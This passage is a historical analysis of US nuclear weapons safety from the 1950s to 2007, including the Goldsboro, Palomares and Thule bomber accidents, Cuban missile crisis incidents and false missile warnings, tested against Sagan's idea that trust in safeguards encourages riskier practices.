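A nuclear bomb contains a core of plutonium or highly enriched uranium inside a shell of ordinary high explosive. To produce a nuclear explosion, the shell has to go off at several points at once and squeeze the core evenly. Older bombs kept the core outside the shell in a separate capsule. R. N. Brodie called this protection "visible and almost absolute" in a 1987 history of weapons safety for Sandia, which appears in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), a collection of declassified papers with a commentary.

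When the sealed pit put the core permanently inside the explosive, two protections replaced the capsule. Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961) called both of them "secondary". One was one-point safety, a property of the explosive shell. If the shell went off at a single point, as it might in a crash, it would squeeze the core unevenly and release almost no nuclear energy, at most the equivalent of four pounds of high explosive. The other was the arming system, a set of switches, timers and batteries that kept the detonators from firing together.

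One-point safety does not help if a fault in the arming system fires the bomb, because the bomb then detonates as designed. In *Accidents and the bomb*, the historian Wellerstein (2014) gives the example of a fire that melts the solder on a circuit board and connects the batteries to the firing switch.

Designers adopted the sealed pit because it used nuclear material more efficiently. In doing so, they replaced a nearly perfect safeguard with several imperfect ones, which served partly to offset a danger that the new design had created. In Sagan's example of the guards, by contrast, managers add a safeguard to a plant that otherwise stays the same.

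### Asking the president

President Eisenhower and General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke optimistically about weapons safety to the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, without knowing that new sealed-pit weapons were about to enter the arsenal. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that made the weapons, pointed out that their assurances had not taken the new design into account. He warned that if the explosive in one of these weapons went off in a crash, it would scatter plutonium, and people might have to leave the area during the cleanup.

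The Joint Chiefs' papers of March 1958 were more reassuring. According to the National Security Archive, the papers described the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion as a "negligible factor" because of various safety controls and the "four separate control mechanisms" needed to detonate a weapon. In the same papers, officers wrote that part of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers, had to be fully armed and on continual alert.

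An aircraft crash can damage all four at once. Sandia Corporation's engineers recognised that severe accidents often combine shock, crushing and fire, and that a series of separate barriers is then likely to be less effective than a design that produces no usable energy or disables itself. They thought the probability of a nuclear explosion from such causes was fairly small, but could "never be assumed to be negligible".

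In August 1958 Air Force officers asked Eisenhower for permission to fly the new weapons. They wanted about 1,000 flights over the fiscal year, with 1,750 weapon loads, counting a bomb again each time it flew. Most of these were for an airborne alert exercise. Every six hours a B-52 would leave Loring Air Force Base in Maine with two bombs for a 20-hour flight, so that three armed bombers would always be in a position to attack the Soviet Union.

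According to the *Briefing for the President on SAC Operations with Sealed-Pit Weapons* (1958), the officers gave two reasons for their request. They said the flights would strengthen deterrence and retaliation, and that sealed-pit weapons could fly fully assembled "within acceptable safety tolerances". No fully assembled weapons had flown before, they said, because the older kind were too hazardous. This is very close to Sagan's mechanism, since a safer weapon made acceptable a practice that the Air Force had avoided as too dangerous.

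The officers made the new weapon look safer by comparison, though, because they measured the sealed-pit bomb against an old bomb with its core already inserted. By their own account, nobody had flown the old bomb that way. Bombers had carried it with the core separate, which made an accidental nuclear explosion practically impossible. The new flights therefore raised that risk from almost nothing to something small.

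The officers used the Mk 39 hydrogen bomb as an example to show how small the risk was. The bomb could not arm itself unless it left the aircraft. To release it, a crew member had to pull a locking pin out of the bomb rack by hand, and someone then had to work the release controls, which would stay off in peacetime. The crew also checked before take-off that the bomb's own safety switch was in the safe position. The officers admitted that they could not rule out an accidental nuclear explosion, but said that the probability of all these things going wrong on the same flight "approaches zero".

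The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* for that meeting records one objection, from John McCone, who now chaired the Atomic Energy Commission. He said an accident could scatter plutonium even without a nuclear detonation, and he recommended that the armed aircraft take off only from Loring. A briefing officer replied that decontamination would not be difficult. Eisenhower asked whether the Air Force could run the test without loading any weapons, and learned that it constantly ran such tests. He was generally agreeable to the proposal but wanted the State Department to look at it first.

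He approved the exercise, called Head Start, in September. The first flights with sealed-pit weapons began on 3 October, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *DOD Maneuver of Special Munitions* (1958) reported that 108 aircraft had flown by the end of the month without an accident or incident. Early the next year, officers briefed Eisenhower on the lessons of the whole exercise. One conclusion was that it had shown weapons safety "to be effective".

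A few hundred flights without an accident couldn't show that safety devices made it acceptable to fly armed bombers around the clock. Even if one flight in 500 ended in a crash, the Air Force would have a better than even chance of completing 300 flights without one. And a flight on which nothing goes wrong barely tests a bomb's safety devices, because the hardest test of those devices is a crash.

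The officers now wanted a bigger exercise than Head Start, which had sent up four B-52s a day. The new one would begin with eight and rise to sixteen. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* for this second meeting, Eisenhower worried that the exercise would create a requirement to continue it. He thought a continuous airborne alert might become essential later but was not yet, and his defence secretary, Neil McElroy, agreed that there was no current military need for one. Eisenhower approved the exercise anyway and told the officers to call it "advance training".

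### Two views of the same risk

In February 1959 the head of SAC, General Thomas Power, and a team at Sandia each wrote about the safety of these weapons. Power told the Air Force Chief of Staff, General Thomas White, that the chance of an accidental detonation was "extremely remote". According to the National Security Archive's summary of his letter, his confidence came partly from the cockpit controls and the two-person rule. But he disliked some other controls, and wanted "a point of balance" between safety on one side and reliability and quick reaction on the other.

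Sandia's study, apparently drafted by a young physicist named Carl Carlson, called nuclear safety "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages". Carlson estimated the chance of a spontaneous detonation at one in a hundred million, excluding human error, which worried him a great deal. He considered what might happen if an officer was overzealous or someone acted on a psychotic impulse. He was also concerned about the cockpit box that crews used to arm their bombs. The Air Force already planned to keep it locked, and another idea was to add a separate "war-peace" switch behind glass, like a fire alarm.

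Carlson and Power both accepted that readiness limited safety, and neither suggested keeping the bombers on the ground. Carlson thought that the military had to give up some safety to have useful weapons. Power trusted the safeguards enough to ask for changes that would make operations easier. Carlson trusted them less. He found the gamble "uncomfortable" and wanted better devices and better accident reports, which the armed services were reluctant to give him.

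Wellerstein, drawing on Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control*, has a plausible explanation for the difference. Safety engineers were remote from the people who handled the weapons. The engineers knew how the devices could fail, while senior Air Force officers saw only data indicating that the weapons were safe. After a while the Air Force no longer told Sandia about every accident, so each side lacked information that the other had. If this is right, the people with the most power to increase exposure were also the most likely to overrate the safeguards, and overcompensation does the most harm when that is true.

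### Goldsboro, step by step

The B-52 that broke up over Goldsboro on 24 January 1961 belonged to the airborne alert force. Its two bombs were Mk 39s, the type the officers had used to explain to Eisenhower why an accident was so unlikely. Sandia investigators worked out what had happened to each bomb.

Both bombs fell because the aircraft broke apart, not because the crew released them, so the locking pins and release controls that the officers had listed in 1958 made no difference.

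As the first bomb fell away, lanyards connecting it to the aircraft pulled out the safing pins that kept a small generator from supplying it with power. The generator started. The bomb's 100-foot parachute then opened as it would in a real attack, and a battery and several other devices came on. The bomb went through its normal arming sequence until it landed, almost intact. It did not explode because its Arm/Safe switch was still on "safe".

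The second bomb lost its safing pins in the same way, but its parachute failed to open, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery. The shock of hitting the ground turned the indicator drum on its Arm/Safe switch to "armed", but also broke the electrical contacts inside the switch, without which the bomb could not fire.

So the impact of one bomb had moved the same kind of switch that kept the other from exploding. The National Security Archive adds that such switches had failed in other incidents. Defence secretary Robert McNamara said two years later that the country had avoided a nuclear explosion "by the slightest margin of chance".

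The Sandia engineer Parker Jones counted three failures among four safeguards on the first bomb, while the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* counts five among six. The difference probably comes from what each counts as a safety device, and in both counts only one held. The breakup of one aircraft had pulled the pins, released the bomb and triggered its parachute, which weakens the argument that redundancy worked because one device held.

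The lanyards complicate the story. They were among the controls that Power had complained about two years before, and he wanted an arrangement that suited his crews better. Because the lanyards armed the bomb at Goldsboro, his complaint looks less like a sacrifice of safety for speed than it would from his letter alone. Sandia's analysts also urged the Air Force to speed up a modification, already under way, that would remove the lanyards from every bomb of this family on airborne alert.

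Power was right about the lanyards, though apparently for operational reasons. This weakens any simple version of the argument in which commanders sacrifice safety and engineers defend it. It also shows how hard it is to know whether removing a control makes a weapon riskier, because the lanyards were part of the arming procedure that the crew controlled and became dangerous only when the aircraft broke apart.

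SAC continued its airborne alert after the Goldsboro crash. According to its official history (Strategic Air Command, 1991), SAC had flown more than 6,000 airborne alert sorties by 1961 and had received permission to announce the flights publicly only six days before the crash. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, it expanded the flights from "indoctrination training" into a full airborne alert.

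This is a problem for the view that commanders flew more because they trusted the devices. If they did, they should have flown less after seeing how close the devices had come to failing. They may have concluded instead that the devices worked, since the last switch had held and engineers were already fixing the lanyards. The simpler explanation is that they thought they needed the bombers in the air whether or not the safeguards were as good as they had said.

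### Palomares and the risk nobody had guarded against

On 17 January 1966 a B-52 on airborne alert collided with its refuelling tanker near Palomares, on the Spanish coast, killing seven crew members. The high explosive went off in two of the four bombs, according to Strategic Air Command, or three, according to the National Security Archive, and scattered plutonium. Another bomb was lost in the Mediterranean for months. The Air Force shipped 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation to the United States.

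There was no nuclear explosion, so the devices worked, but they had never protected against what did happen. Switches and timers stop the detonators from firing in the right order, but a fire or an impact can still set off the explosive around the core. Once the core was permanently inside the bomb, any such explosion could spread it across the countryside.

An appendix to Sandia Corporation's 1961 report lists at least six accidents in the 1950s in which a bomb's high explosive went off. In one of them, in South Carolina in 1958, a crew member released a bomb by mistake and it damaged civilian property. Strauss and McCone had both said what would follow if the explosive in a sealed-pit weapon went off. In August 1958 the danger seemed limited, because someone had written by hand on the text of the briefing that only 10 per cent of SAC's weapons would contain any plutonium by the following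 summer. Those weapons were Mk 28s, the same type of bomb that later fell at Palomares.

The officers were using a safeguard against nuclear detonation to justify accepting the risks of both detonation and contamination. Their claim that a detonation was nearly impossible was roughly correct, or at least no accident disproved it. But it did not apply to contamination, which every extra flight made more likely. In his account of overcompensation, Sagan treats a safeguard as if it protected against the whole risk that people go on to take. A partial safeguard can do more harm, because people can lose protection against one danger while gaining it against another, without noticing that the two are different.

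Brodie's 1987 history suggests that even the protection against nuclear explosions was less certain than the officers had believed. In the mid-1970s Sandia's experts found that they could not predict what would make the weapons detonate in certain kinds of accident, or calculate how unsafe a given weapon was. Senior officials answered that since no accidental detonation had ever happened, it was acceptable to do more studies and improve things gradually. Sandia's staff thought this far too relaxed, and identified four weapons that needed urgent attention, including the Mk 28, later renamed the B-28.

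Brodie concluded that nobody could claim to be doing everything possible for safety while the military kept weapons fully assembled on combat-ready aircraft and missiles. As he saw it, operations set the level of risk, and designers had to make the weapons as safe as those operations allowed.

### Which came first?

SAC wanted more bombers on alert before it had many sealed-pit weapons. Its planners prepared a briefing on the alert concept in March 1956 because they feared that a surprise Soviet attack would destroy the bombers on the ground. In a letter from Strategic Air Command (1957), Power told White that 129 bombers had gone on ground alert that month with 138 weapons, and that he wanted a third of the force ready to take off within fifteen minutes. He complained about a shortage of tankers, unsuitable bases, slow aircraft production and his lack of authority to use the weapons. He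 did not mention safety devices as a reason to go faster, or the lack of them as a reason to go slower.

The Sandia engineers gave a similar account in a short history at the end of Sandia Corporation's 1961 report, tracing three changes of the 1950s to separate causes. Sealed pits came from the search for efficiency. "Wooden" bombs, which needed almost no maintenance, came from the burden of looking after a growing stockpile. Alert came from the fear that Soviet missiles and bombers would leave too little warning. The engineers wrote that the three had then "meshed together". They also described a routine in which the military first decided what it needed to do and designers then developed weapons safe enough to do it.

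Politicians wanted airborne alert too. According to another State Department memorandum of the period, Twining told Eisenhower that Senator Stuart Symington had asked him in Congress how many aircraft were on airborne alert that day. Meanwhile, Power told Congress that the country "must get on with this airborne alert".

Safety devices fairly clearly did not create the wish for airborne alert, but Sagan's argument does not require that they did. In his nuclear plant example, the managers had long wanted to do something profitable and risky, and the new guards removed their reason for holding back. The important question is whether Eisenhower, who had to give permission, would have refused without the assurances about safety.

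Eisenhower probably would not have agreed to a peacetime exercise if the officers had told him that there was a real chance of a hydrogen bomb exploding over Maine. They said that hazards had kept assembled weapons on the ground until then. They also offered to make his approval subject to the safety controls they had described, which suggests that they expected him to care about them. Eisenhower asked whether the exercise could be done without weapons, and a few months later he doubted that the country needed a continuous airborne alert yet.

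Air Force leaders had also reasoned this way about a different safeguard. Under a procedure called "Fail Safe", bombers would turn back unless they received an order to go on. White wrote in March 1958 that this made it appropriate to launch the alert bombers on an uncertain warning of attack, because he could get them airborne "without the slightest risk" if the alarm was false (State Department, *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*). He accepted the practice explicitly because of the safeguard, but he overstated its protection by ignoring crashes, which could happen on any launch.

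Some evidence suggests that safety devices were not what made the flights acceptable. The officers ended their briefing by saying that the military requirement far outweighed the peacetime risks, which would be a reason to fly even if those risks were larger. Eisenhower accepted the risk of scattered plutonium after McCone had warned him about it, and no device reduced that risk. The flights also ended for reasons that had little to do with the devices. Strategic Air Command says that Palomares and the 1968 crash near Thule contributed, but that high costs and the arrival of reliable missiles mattered more. The command might prefer that explanation in its official history to admitting that two accidents had forced a change, and the Union of Concerned Scientists notes that the flights stopped the day after the Thule crash.

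The most reasonable reading is that the demand for the flights came first and the devices helped to get them approved by changing what the officers could honestly tell the president. In Sagan's terms, the person who gave permission overcompensated, while the people asking for it would probably have flown anyway. In 1961, engineers at Sandia wrote that more safety "may make a higher degree of readiness tenable". They meant this as a reason for the military to welcome safety devices, but it also describes how those devices could lead to more flights.

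The main missing evidence is a record of SAC being refused permission to fly assembled weapons. The officers told Eisenhower that such weapons had never flown because of the hazards, so there should be a rule against it, and SAC may have asked for an exception. If SAC was refused on safety grounds and a later approval cited the new devices, the case for overcompensation would be very strong. If nobody asked before 1958, or the old bombs were kept apart from their cores for some other reason, the devices were probably just a convenient thing to mention. Eisenhower's reasons for approving the flights that September would also help, as would the passages on safety controls that censors cut from the transcript of the briefing.

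## Which of Sagan's near-accidents came from trust in backups?

Hardly any of the near-accidents in *The Limits of Safety* clearly came from trust in backups. Most came from single faults that disabled several safeguards together, equipment that crews set up in a hurry, or routines that nobody stopped when a crisis began. The closest case to overcompensation is the 1968 bomber crash near Thule, the subject of the book's fourth chapter, "Redundancy and Reliability".

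Fear of a Soviet attack gave commanders a strong reason to take the same risks anyway, so it is hard to show that trust in a safeguard was the cause.

### Three ways to check on one radar

Thule Air Base in Greenland had one of the three radars of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), and the others were in Alaska and Britain. According to Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, planners expected the three radars to cover almost the whole Russian land mass in overlapping layers and to give at least 15 minutes' warning before missiles landed.

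An attacker would want to destroy such a radar first, so officers had to treat lost contact with it as a possible sign of war. But radios and telephone lines also break down. Two headquarters needed to tell an attack from a breakdown. SAC in Omaha would send the bombers, and NORAD in Colorado ran North American air defence and received the radars' warnings.

Phillips's *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started Accidental Nuclear War* describes three links between Thule and NORAD. Phillips was a physician who campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons, and where accounts of an incident differed he followed Sagan's. One link was ordinary radio. Another was the "bomb alarm", a set of sensors the United States had installed near military sites and cities. A sensor would detect the flash of a nuclear explosion and send a signal before the blast destroyed it. Command posts saw a green light when all was well,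 red for an explosion, and yellow if a sensor had stopped working or lost contact.

The remaining link was the armed B-52. According to Nukestrat's *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland*, its mission, code-named Hard Head, was to keep the base and its radar under continuous visual surveillance. The crew could also relay messages by radio.

Together these checks could distinguish a fault from an attack. A broken cable would turn the alarm yellow, and the crew would see that the base was undamaged. If a Soviet warhead had struck, the alarm would turn red and the crew would either report the destruction or have been killed.

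The bomb alarm needed a backup because it could falsely signal a nuclear explosion. During the great power failure in the north-eastern United States in November 1965, every alarm in the area should have turned yellow. Circuit errors turned two of them red, in different cities, as officials would have expected if nuclear explosions had caused the blackout. The command centre of the Office of Emergency Planning, a civilian agency, went on full alert, but the military apparently did not.

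### Four minutes in November 1961

The B-52 over Thule seems to have been useful early on. Before dawn on 24 November 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, lights on a signal board at SAC's underground headquarters indicated a problem with the radars. Officers tried to reach NORAD and found those lines dead too. According to Fryklund (1962), in *4-Minute Nightmare*, a report in The Washington Star, General Power then picked up a red telephone connected to every SAC base and ordered all the bombers on alert to taxi to their runways and be ready to take off.

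The lines came back after a little over four minutes, but SAC let the bombers continue to the runways as an extra precaution. Twelve and a half minutes after Power's order, half of SAC's bomber force was waiting to take off with hydrogen bombs on board.

All the lines between SAC and NORAD, including commercial telephone circuits, ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. SAC and NORAD had believed that the routes were independent. The Pentagon would not tell Fryklund the exact cause, but he learned that the backup lines had all run together at one point, apparently because of a design mistake, and that engineers had since separated them.

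This was a common-mode failure, and mistaken trust in the backups made it more frightening. Fryklund writes that duplicate circuits had made a simultaneous breakdown impossible in theory. So when one happened, officers had to take the possibility of an attack more seriously.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance of a Soviet attack that night was one in 10,000, and officers put the chance of all the lines failing by accident at one in a million. Dead lines would then be 100 times more likely to mean an attack than an accident. But if a single relay station could cut every line and failed one night in 1,000, dead lines would be ten times more likely to mean an accident. By overrating how independent their lines were, the officers would have wrongly concluded that an attack was more likely.

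Fortunately they had other evidence. Intelligence officers had seen no Soviet preparations for an attack and thought the Soviet Union had too few missiles and bombers to do more than wound the United States.

Accounts differ about what ended the alarm. Phillips writes that SAC reached the B-52 near Thule by radio, and that its crew contacted the radar stations and reported that no attack had taken place. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation's *Threatening Coincidence* credits the bomber's message alone with averting a response. Fryklund doesn't mention the plane and says the lines simply came back. This omission isn't strong evidence against Phillips, because the Thule flights were secret and officials giving Fryklund the story would have had reason to leave them out. But the claim in *Threatening Coincidence* is too strong, since Power had sent his aircraft only as far as the runways.

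Trust in another safeguard, the Fail Safe procedure, may have influenced Power's order. Officials told Fryklund that if the bombers had taken off, leaders would still have had at least two hours to check the alarm before giving a final order to attack. Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* describes SAC using the same procedure with older radars across northern Canada and Alaska. When operators saw shapes they could not identify, alert crews would take off towards their targets, because SAC expected to know whether the attack was real well before the crews had to turn back.

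That policy is a good example of overcompensation and follows the reasoning General White gave in 1958, but it explains the November alert poorly. Power was receiving nothing from either the radars or NORAD in the middle of a crisis, so he had less reason to wait than Time's procedure required, yet he kept the bombers on the ground.

The safeguard may also have been weaker than officials said. A reader told Phillips that he had been a technician at Plattsburgh Air Force Base, in New York State, during the alert. He recalled that the order first arrived as an "Alpha" alert, under which bombers would fly straight to their targets without waiting for another order, and that a correction came before any had taken off. If he was right, one garbled message could have removed the procedure everyone relied on. This is one man's memory long after the event, and it doesn't match the order that Fryklund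 says Power gave, though a message can change on its way to a base.

### What a detonation at Thule would have looked like

On 21 January 1968, a fire broke out on the B-52 watching Thule. The pilot prepared for an emergency landing at the base, but conditions on board worsened so fast that the crew had to bail out. Phillips writes that they had no time to contact SAC headquarters. According to a declassified account in the National Security Archive's *Thule Crash Cleanup Operations* (1968), the abandoned plane made an unexplained U-turn, lost 9,000 feet in about 20 miles, and hit the sea ice about seven and a half miles from the base. Six of the seven men survived, after parachuting in light flight clothing in −32°F cold.

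The fuel and the high explosive in the four bombs blew up, but there was no nuclear explosion. Sagan worried about what officers in Colorado and Omaha would have seen if there had been one. The bomb alarm would have turned red, and both the direct radio link to the base and the link through the B-52 would have gone dead. All three checks would have indicated that the Soviet Union had destroyed the radar and the plane guarding it.

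People at Thule had tracked the bomber on radar, so they knew it had crashed. But a nuclear explosion close to the base could have killed them or cut their communications before they told anyone. Officials in Washington would have struggled to work out what had happened, because the president's approved map of bomber routes showed no flight near Thule. The route had apparently changed without anyone telling the White House.

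The chance of such an explosion was probably small. The bombs' high explosive did go off without causing a nuclear explosion, as one-point safety required. Phillips argues that nobody could guarantee this at the time, and Sandia's later doubts about the Mk 28, the type of bomb on this plane, partly support him. Commanders would also have had reason to hesitate, because the radars in Alaska and Britain would have detected no missiles. But commanders would have had only minutes to think, and sabotage or an attack by aircraft would also have fitted the signals.

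This backup could destroy what it was meant to protect, like the extra engine on Sagan's airliner. The alarm system would then have reported the explosion correctly, but officers would have misunderstood its cause.

### Why did the monitor carry bombs?

The crew could have watched the base just as well from a plane without nuclear weapons. SAC showed this after the crash by continuing the monitoring flights without the weapons. By December 1969, the Thule monitor was also staying out of Greenland's airspace, according to Nukestrat.

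The Thule monitor carried bombs because it was also part of SAC's airborne alert force, which kept up to twelve armed bombers in the air. Removing the bombs would have left SAC with one fewer armed bomber, and nobody seems to have thought the Thule flights were dangerous enough to justify that.

Trust in the bombs' safety devices might explain this. Officers had cited those devices to persuade Eisenhower to allow flights with sealed-pit weapons, and without that approval there would have been no armed B-52 over Thule. In this sense overcompensation may have contributed to the accident. But sending an armed bomber to circle above the country's most important early-warning radar was a separate decision.

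To show that this choice was overcompensation, a historian would need evidence that SAC recognised the danger of a crash beside the radar and accepted it because the bombs were so unlikely to explode. Planners seem more likely to have overlooked the danger, because if they had seen it, they could easily have removed it by using an unarmed plane.

The radar had to be far north, in an exposed place, to see missiles early, and the push to respond more quickly to its warnings came from the White House, so neither risk clearly came from confidence in the monitor. Fryklund reports that SAC had been working towards having a third of its bombers on 15-minute alert when President Kennedy raised the goal to a half, which some officers thought impossible.

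The day after the crash, SAC ordered nuclear weapons off its airborne alert aircraft. The timing had a lot to do with Denmark, which governed Greenland, officially did not allow nuclear weapons there, and was less than 48 hours from a national election. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the US ambassador, Katherine White, warned on 22 January that the repercussions in Denmark "may be severe". Within hours, the Danish foreign minister announced that his government assumed no American aircraft carried nuclear weapons over Greenland.

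That assumption was wrong. Nukestrat estimates that four to eight nuclear bombs had been in Greenland's airspace at any moment for almost a decade. The National Security Archive's *Greenland "Green Light"* reports that a Danish prime minister had also secretly acquiesced in American nuclear deployments there. After the crash, the US embassy urged Washington to say that the bomber had been "diverted" to Thule and was not on a routine flight there, and this false story became the official one.

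SAC kept flying armed bombers for two years after Palomares. The safety devices performed no worse at Thule, so a loss of trust in them can hardly explain why the flights ended in 1968 rather than 1966. Danish anger explains it better, along with the costs and new missiles that SAC gave as its main reasons.

### The missile crisis

The DEFCON scale runs from 5 in normal peacetime to 1 for imminent war. US forces went to DEFCON 3 when the Cuban missile crisis became public in October 1962, and SAC went to DEFCON 2 on 24 October. The crisis itself was therefore an obvious reason to adopt riskier practices.

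**Volk Field.** Around midnight on 25 October, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which automatically rang at other bases in the area. At Volk Field, Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, and it sounded the klaxon that ordered nuclear-armed F-106A interceptors into the air. The pilots had learned there would be no practice alerts at DEFCON 3, so they believed war had begun. Their planes were starting down the runway when someone raced out from the command centre in a car and signalled them to stop.

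Two safeguards helped cause this alarm. The alarms were linked to warn every base if saboteurs attacked one, but the link spread a local mistake across the region. The ban on practice alerts was meant to prevent confusion, but it also meant the pilots could not explain the alarm as a drill, which might have made them pause. The duplicate lines had similarly led SAC to discount an innocent explanation the year before.

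Neither safeguard seems to have led anyone to put nuclear weapons on the interceptors or to keep the planes ready for take-off. The Air Force did both because it expected Soviet bombers. The Volk Field incident came from a wiring fault in a tightly coupled system, which fits Perrow's theory much better than overcompensation.

**Vandenberg.** At this base in California, the Air Force was fitting nuclear warheads to its intercontinental missiles but had left one Atlas unarmed for a test flight that it had scheduled before the crisis. It launched the missile at 4 a.m. on 26 October without any further order from Washington. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) reproduces Sagan's account, in which he remarks on the irony that leaders were closely watching Soviet missiles in Cuba while an American one took off without their knowledge. (Phillips calls the missile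 a Titan, but Sagan's own text has Atlas.)

The danger was that the Soviet Union might know about the warheads but not about the test. Phillips assumes that Soviet observers were watching American missiles as closely as Americans were watching theirs. Michael Krepon, in the Arms Control Wonk piece, is less worried because Moscow had no early-warning satellite in orbit that could have detected the launch.

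Krepon suggests that the base commander may not have connected the test with the crisis, or may even have wanted to send the Kremlin a message. In either case, no safeguard encouraged him. The test was already approved, so he did not have to decide to take a new risk. The missing safeguard was a requirement to check whether a test that was harmless in September was still harmless in October.

Another test that day had a similar fault. A Titan II launched from Florida worried operators at the Moorestown radar in New Jersey until they plotted its course and saw that it would not land in the United States. The authorities ordered advance notice of test launches for radar sites only afterwards.

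**Malmstrom.** Crews at this Montana base were preparing the first Minuteman missiles, a new solid-fuel type that could launch quickly. When SAC went to DEFCON 2, they sped up the work and skipped the normal handover procedures and safety checks. The equipment and codes that enabled a launch were normally kept in separate storage. No armed guards were available to escort them when the first missile was ready on 26 October, so the crews put everything in the silo. Phillips concludes that a single operator could then have launched a fully armed missile at a target in the US war plan. Over the following days the crews repeatedly took missiles off alert to correct faults, then put them back on alert.

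The Malmstrom case looks a little like the aspirin caps, where parents with one barrier stopped using another, but it is better described as improvisation than overcompensation. The recorded reason for giving up separate storage is a shortage of guards during a rush, and the officers would presumably have done the same with fewer safeguards left. It would count as overcompensation if they had reasoned that their crews were so reliable, or the missile's other controls so good, that they could do without separate storage.

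**The lost U-2.** U-2 spy planes flying from Alaska had sometimes strayed into Soviet airspace, including once in August 1962. During the crisis, their pilots had orders to stay at least 100 miles from Soviet airspace. On the night of 26 October, one pilot flew a new route over the North Pole, where he could check his position only by sextant. The northern lights spoiled his readings, and he drifted over the Chukotka peninsula in eastern Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to shoot him down. He ran out of fuel and glided towards Alaska, while American F-102A fighters flew out to escort him and keep the Soviet planes out of American airspace. The F-102As carried nuclear missiles, which Phillips says any of their pilots could have fired at his own discretion.

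The 100-mile limit is the safeguard that people might have trusted too much. A commander who believed in it could have thought a polar flight acceptable during the crisis. But the limit only helped pilots who knew where they were, and the new route took away their best means of finding their position. The mission had nothing to do with Cuba, and the simplest explanation for why it went ahead is that nobody thought to cancel it.

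The escort fighters carried nuclear missiles for a separate reason, the higher alert. A pilot trying to protect a colleague had a nuclear weapon to do it with, and the cockpit lacked redundancy because there was no second person to stop him.

SAC had received a similar warning about its own flights. In August 1962 an armed B-52 on airborne alert flew 20 degrees off course and came within 300 miles of Soviet airspace near Wrangel Island, where Americans believed the Soviets had interceptors with a range of 400 miles. SAC decided to use a less provocative route but had not issued the orders by October, so its bombers flew the old route around the clock throughout the crisis. No added safeguard had reassured anyone about the danger, so slow paperwork is a more likely cause than trust in backups.

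### When several screens repeat one mistake

False warnings of missile attack show how hard it is to make a backup independent. On 28 October 1962, operators at Moorestown were running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon. They confused the two and reported by telephone that a warhead would land 18 miles west of Tampa, Florida, at 9:02 a.m. NORAD alerted its whole command. Overlapping radars should have provided a check on the report, but they were not working, and the unit that normally told Moorestown about passing satellites was busy with other duties.

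That afternoon operators at Laredo, a radar station in Texas, mistook another satellite for two missiles over Georgia. The Air Force had rushed the station into service as a backup, and it had only just begun work. NORAD thought the warning had come from Moorestown, which it considered more reliable, and Moorestown did not correct the mistake. Officers therefore believed the false alarm more readily, but their misplaced trust did not lead them to run the forces more dangerously.

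Two later cases resemble the relay failure. On 9 November 1979, displays at four command centres showed a full-scale Soviet missile attack because an exercise tape was running on the live warning computer. On two days in June 1980, a faulty computer chip made displays at several command posts show missiles that did not exist, and bomber crews started their engines both times. An officer who telephoned another command post to compare screens would have heard what sounded like confirmation, although both screens were showing the same error.

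A check outside the shared computer ended the 1979 alarm. NORAD contacted PAVE PAWS, a separate radar system, which had detected no missiles. The warning satellites had detected none either, and the conference assessing the threat ended within six minutes. Redundancy worked well in cases like this, and they don't fit a sweeping claim that backups make nuclear forces more dangerous.

### Sagan's own later example

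In a 2013 review of a book on weapons accidents for The American Scholar, Sagan wrote that each extra precaution makes a system more complex and gives its operators a false sense of confidence. His example was an incident in August 2007, when crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52. The pilots flew them to Louisiana, believing the missiles were conventional. The plane spent more than 24 hours on runways at Minot and the Louisiana base without the special guards that nuclear weapons require. Sagan explained that nobody double-checked the missiles because everyone assumed somebody else would.

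This is the clearest case here of danger that came from trusting a backup, and it is social shirking. The people involved didn't know they were flying nuclear weapons, so trust in the checks did not lead them to fly such weapons more often or in a riskier way.

The table lists the safeguard in each case that people might have trusted, the dangerous practice, and the mechanism that best fits the evidence.

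| Incident | Safeguard | Dangerous practice | Evidence that trust led to the practice | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay failure, 1961 | Duplicate lines; recall of bombers | Moving armed bombers on an unconfirmed signal | Good for SAC's general policy, weak for that night | Common-mode failure |
| Thule crash, 1968 | Bombs' safety devices; B-52 as monitor | Circling an armed bomber above the radar | Indirect, through the approval of armed flights | Common-mode failure, with overcompensation possible |
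| Volk Field, 1962 | Linked alarms; ban on practice alerts | Keeping nuclear-armed interceptors ready | None | Wiring fault that spread |
| Vandenberg, 1962 | Prior approval of the test | Launching a missile during the crisis | None | Routine that nobody stopped |
| Malmstrom, 1962 | Separate storage of launch codes | Putting codes and missile together | None; guards were short | Improvisation |
| Lost U-2, 1962 | 100-mile limit | Polar flight; nuclear-armed escorts | None | Navigation error during a high alert |
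| Minot, 2007 | Checks by other people | Loading missiles without checking them | Strong, on Sagan's account | Social shirking |

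## Do locks and safety aid encourage states to deploy weapons more riskily?

Sagan warned about overcompensation in the nuclear forces of countries that had only recently built a bomb. The warning appears in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, his book-length debate with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz. Waltz argued that the spread of nuclear weapons would make war less likely, because even a small chance of retaliation makes leaders cautious. Sagan answered that military organisations with their own routines and interests run the arsenals, and he expected them to have accidents.

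Sagan thought new arsenals would be more accident-prone than the American one. Poorer countries might lack the money for good safety devices, and countries that built weapons in secret could not test their designs fully. One UN inspector who knew the design of Iraq's unfinished bomb thought a rifle bullet could set it off. Neighbours such as India and Pakistan would have little time to check a warning. But Sagan expected most of these dangers to arise only once the countries deployed fully assembled weapons.

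### What Sagan would share

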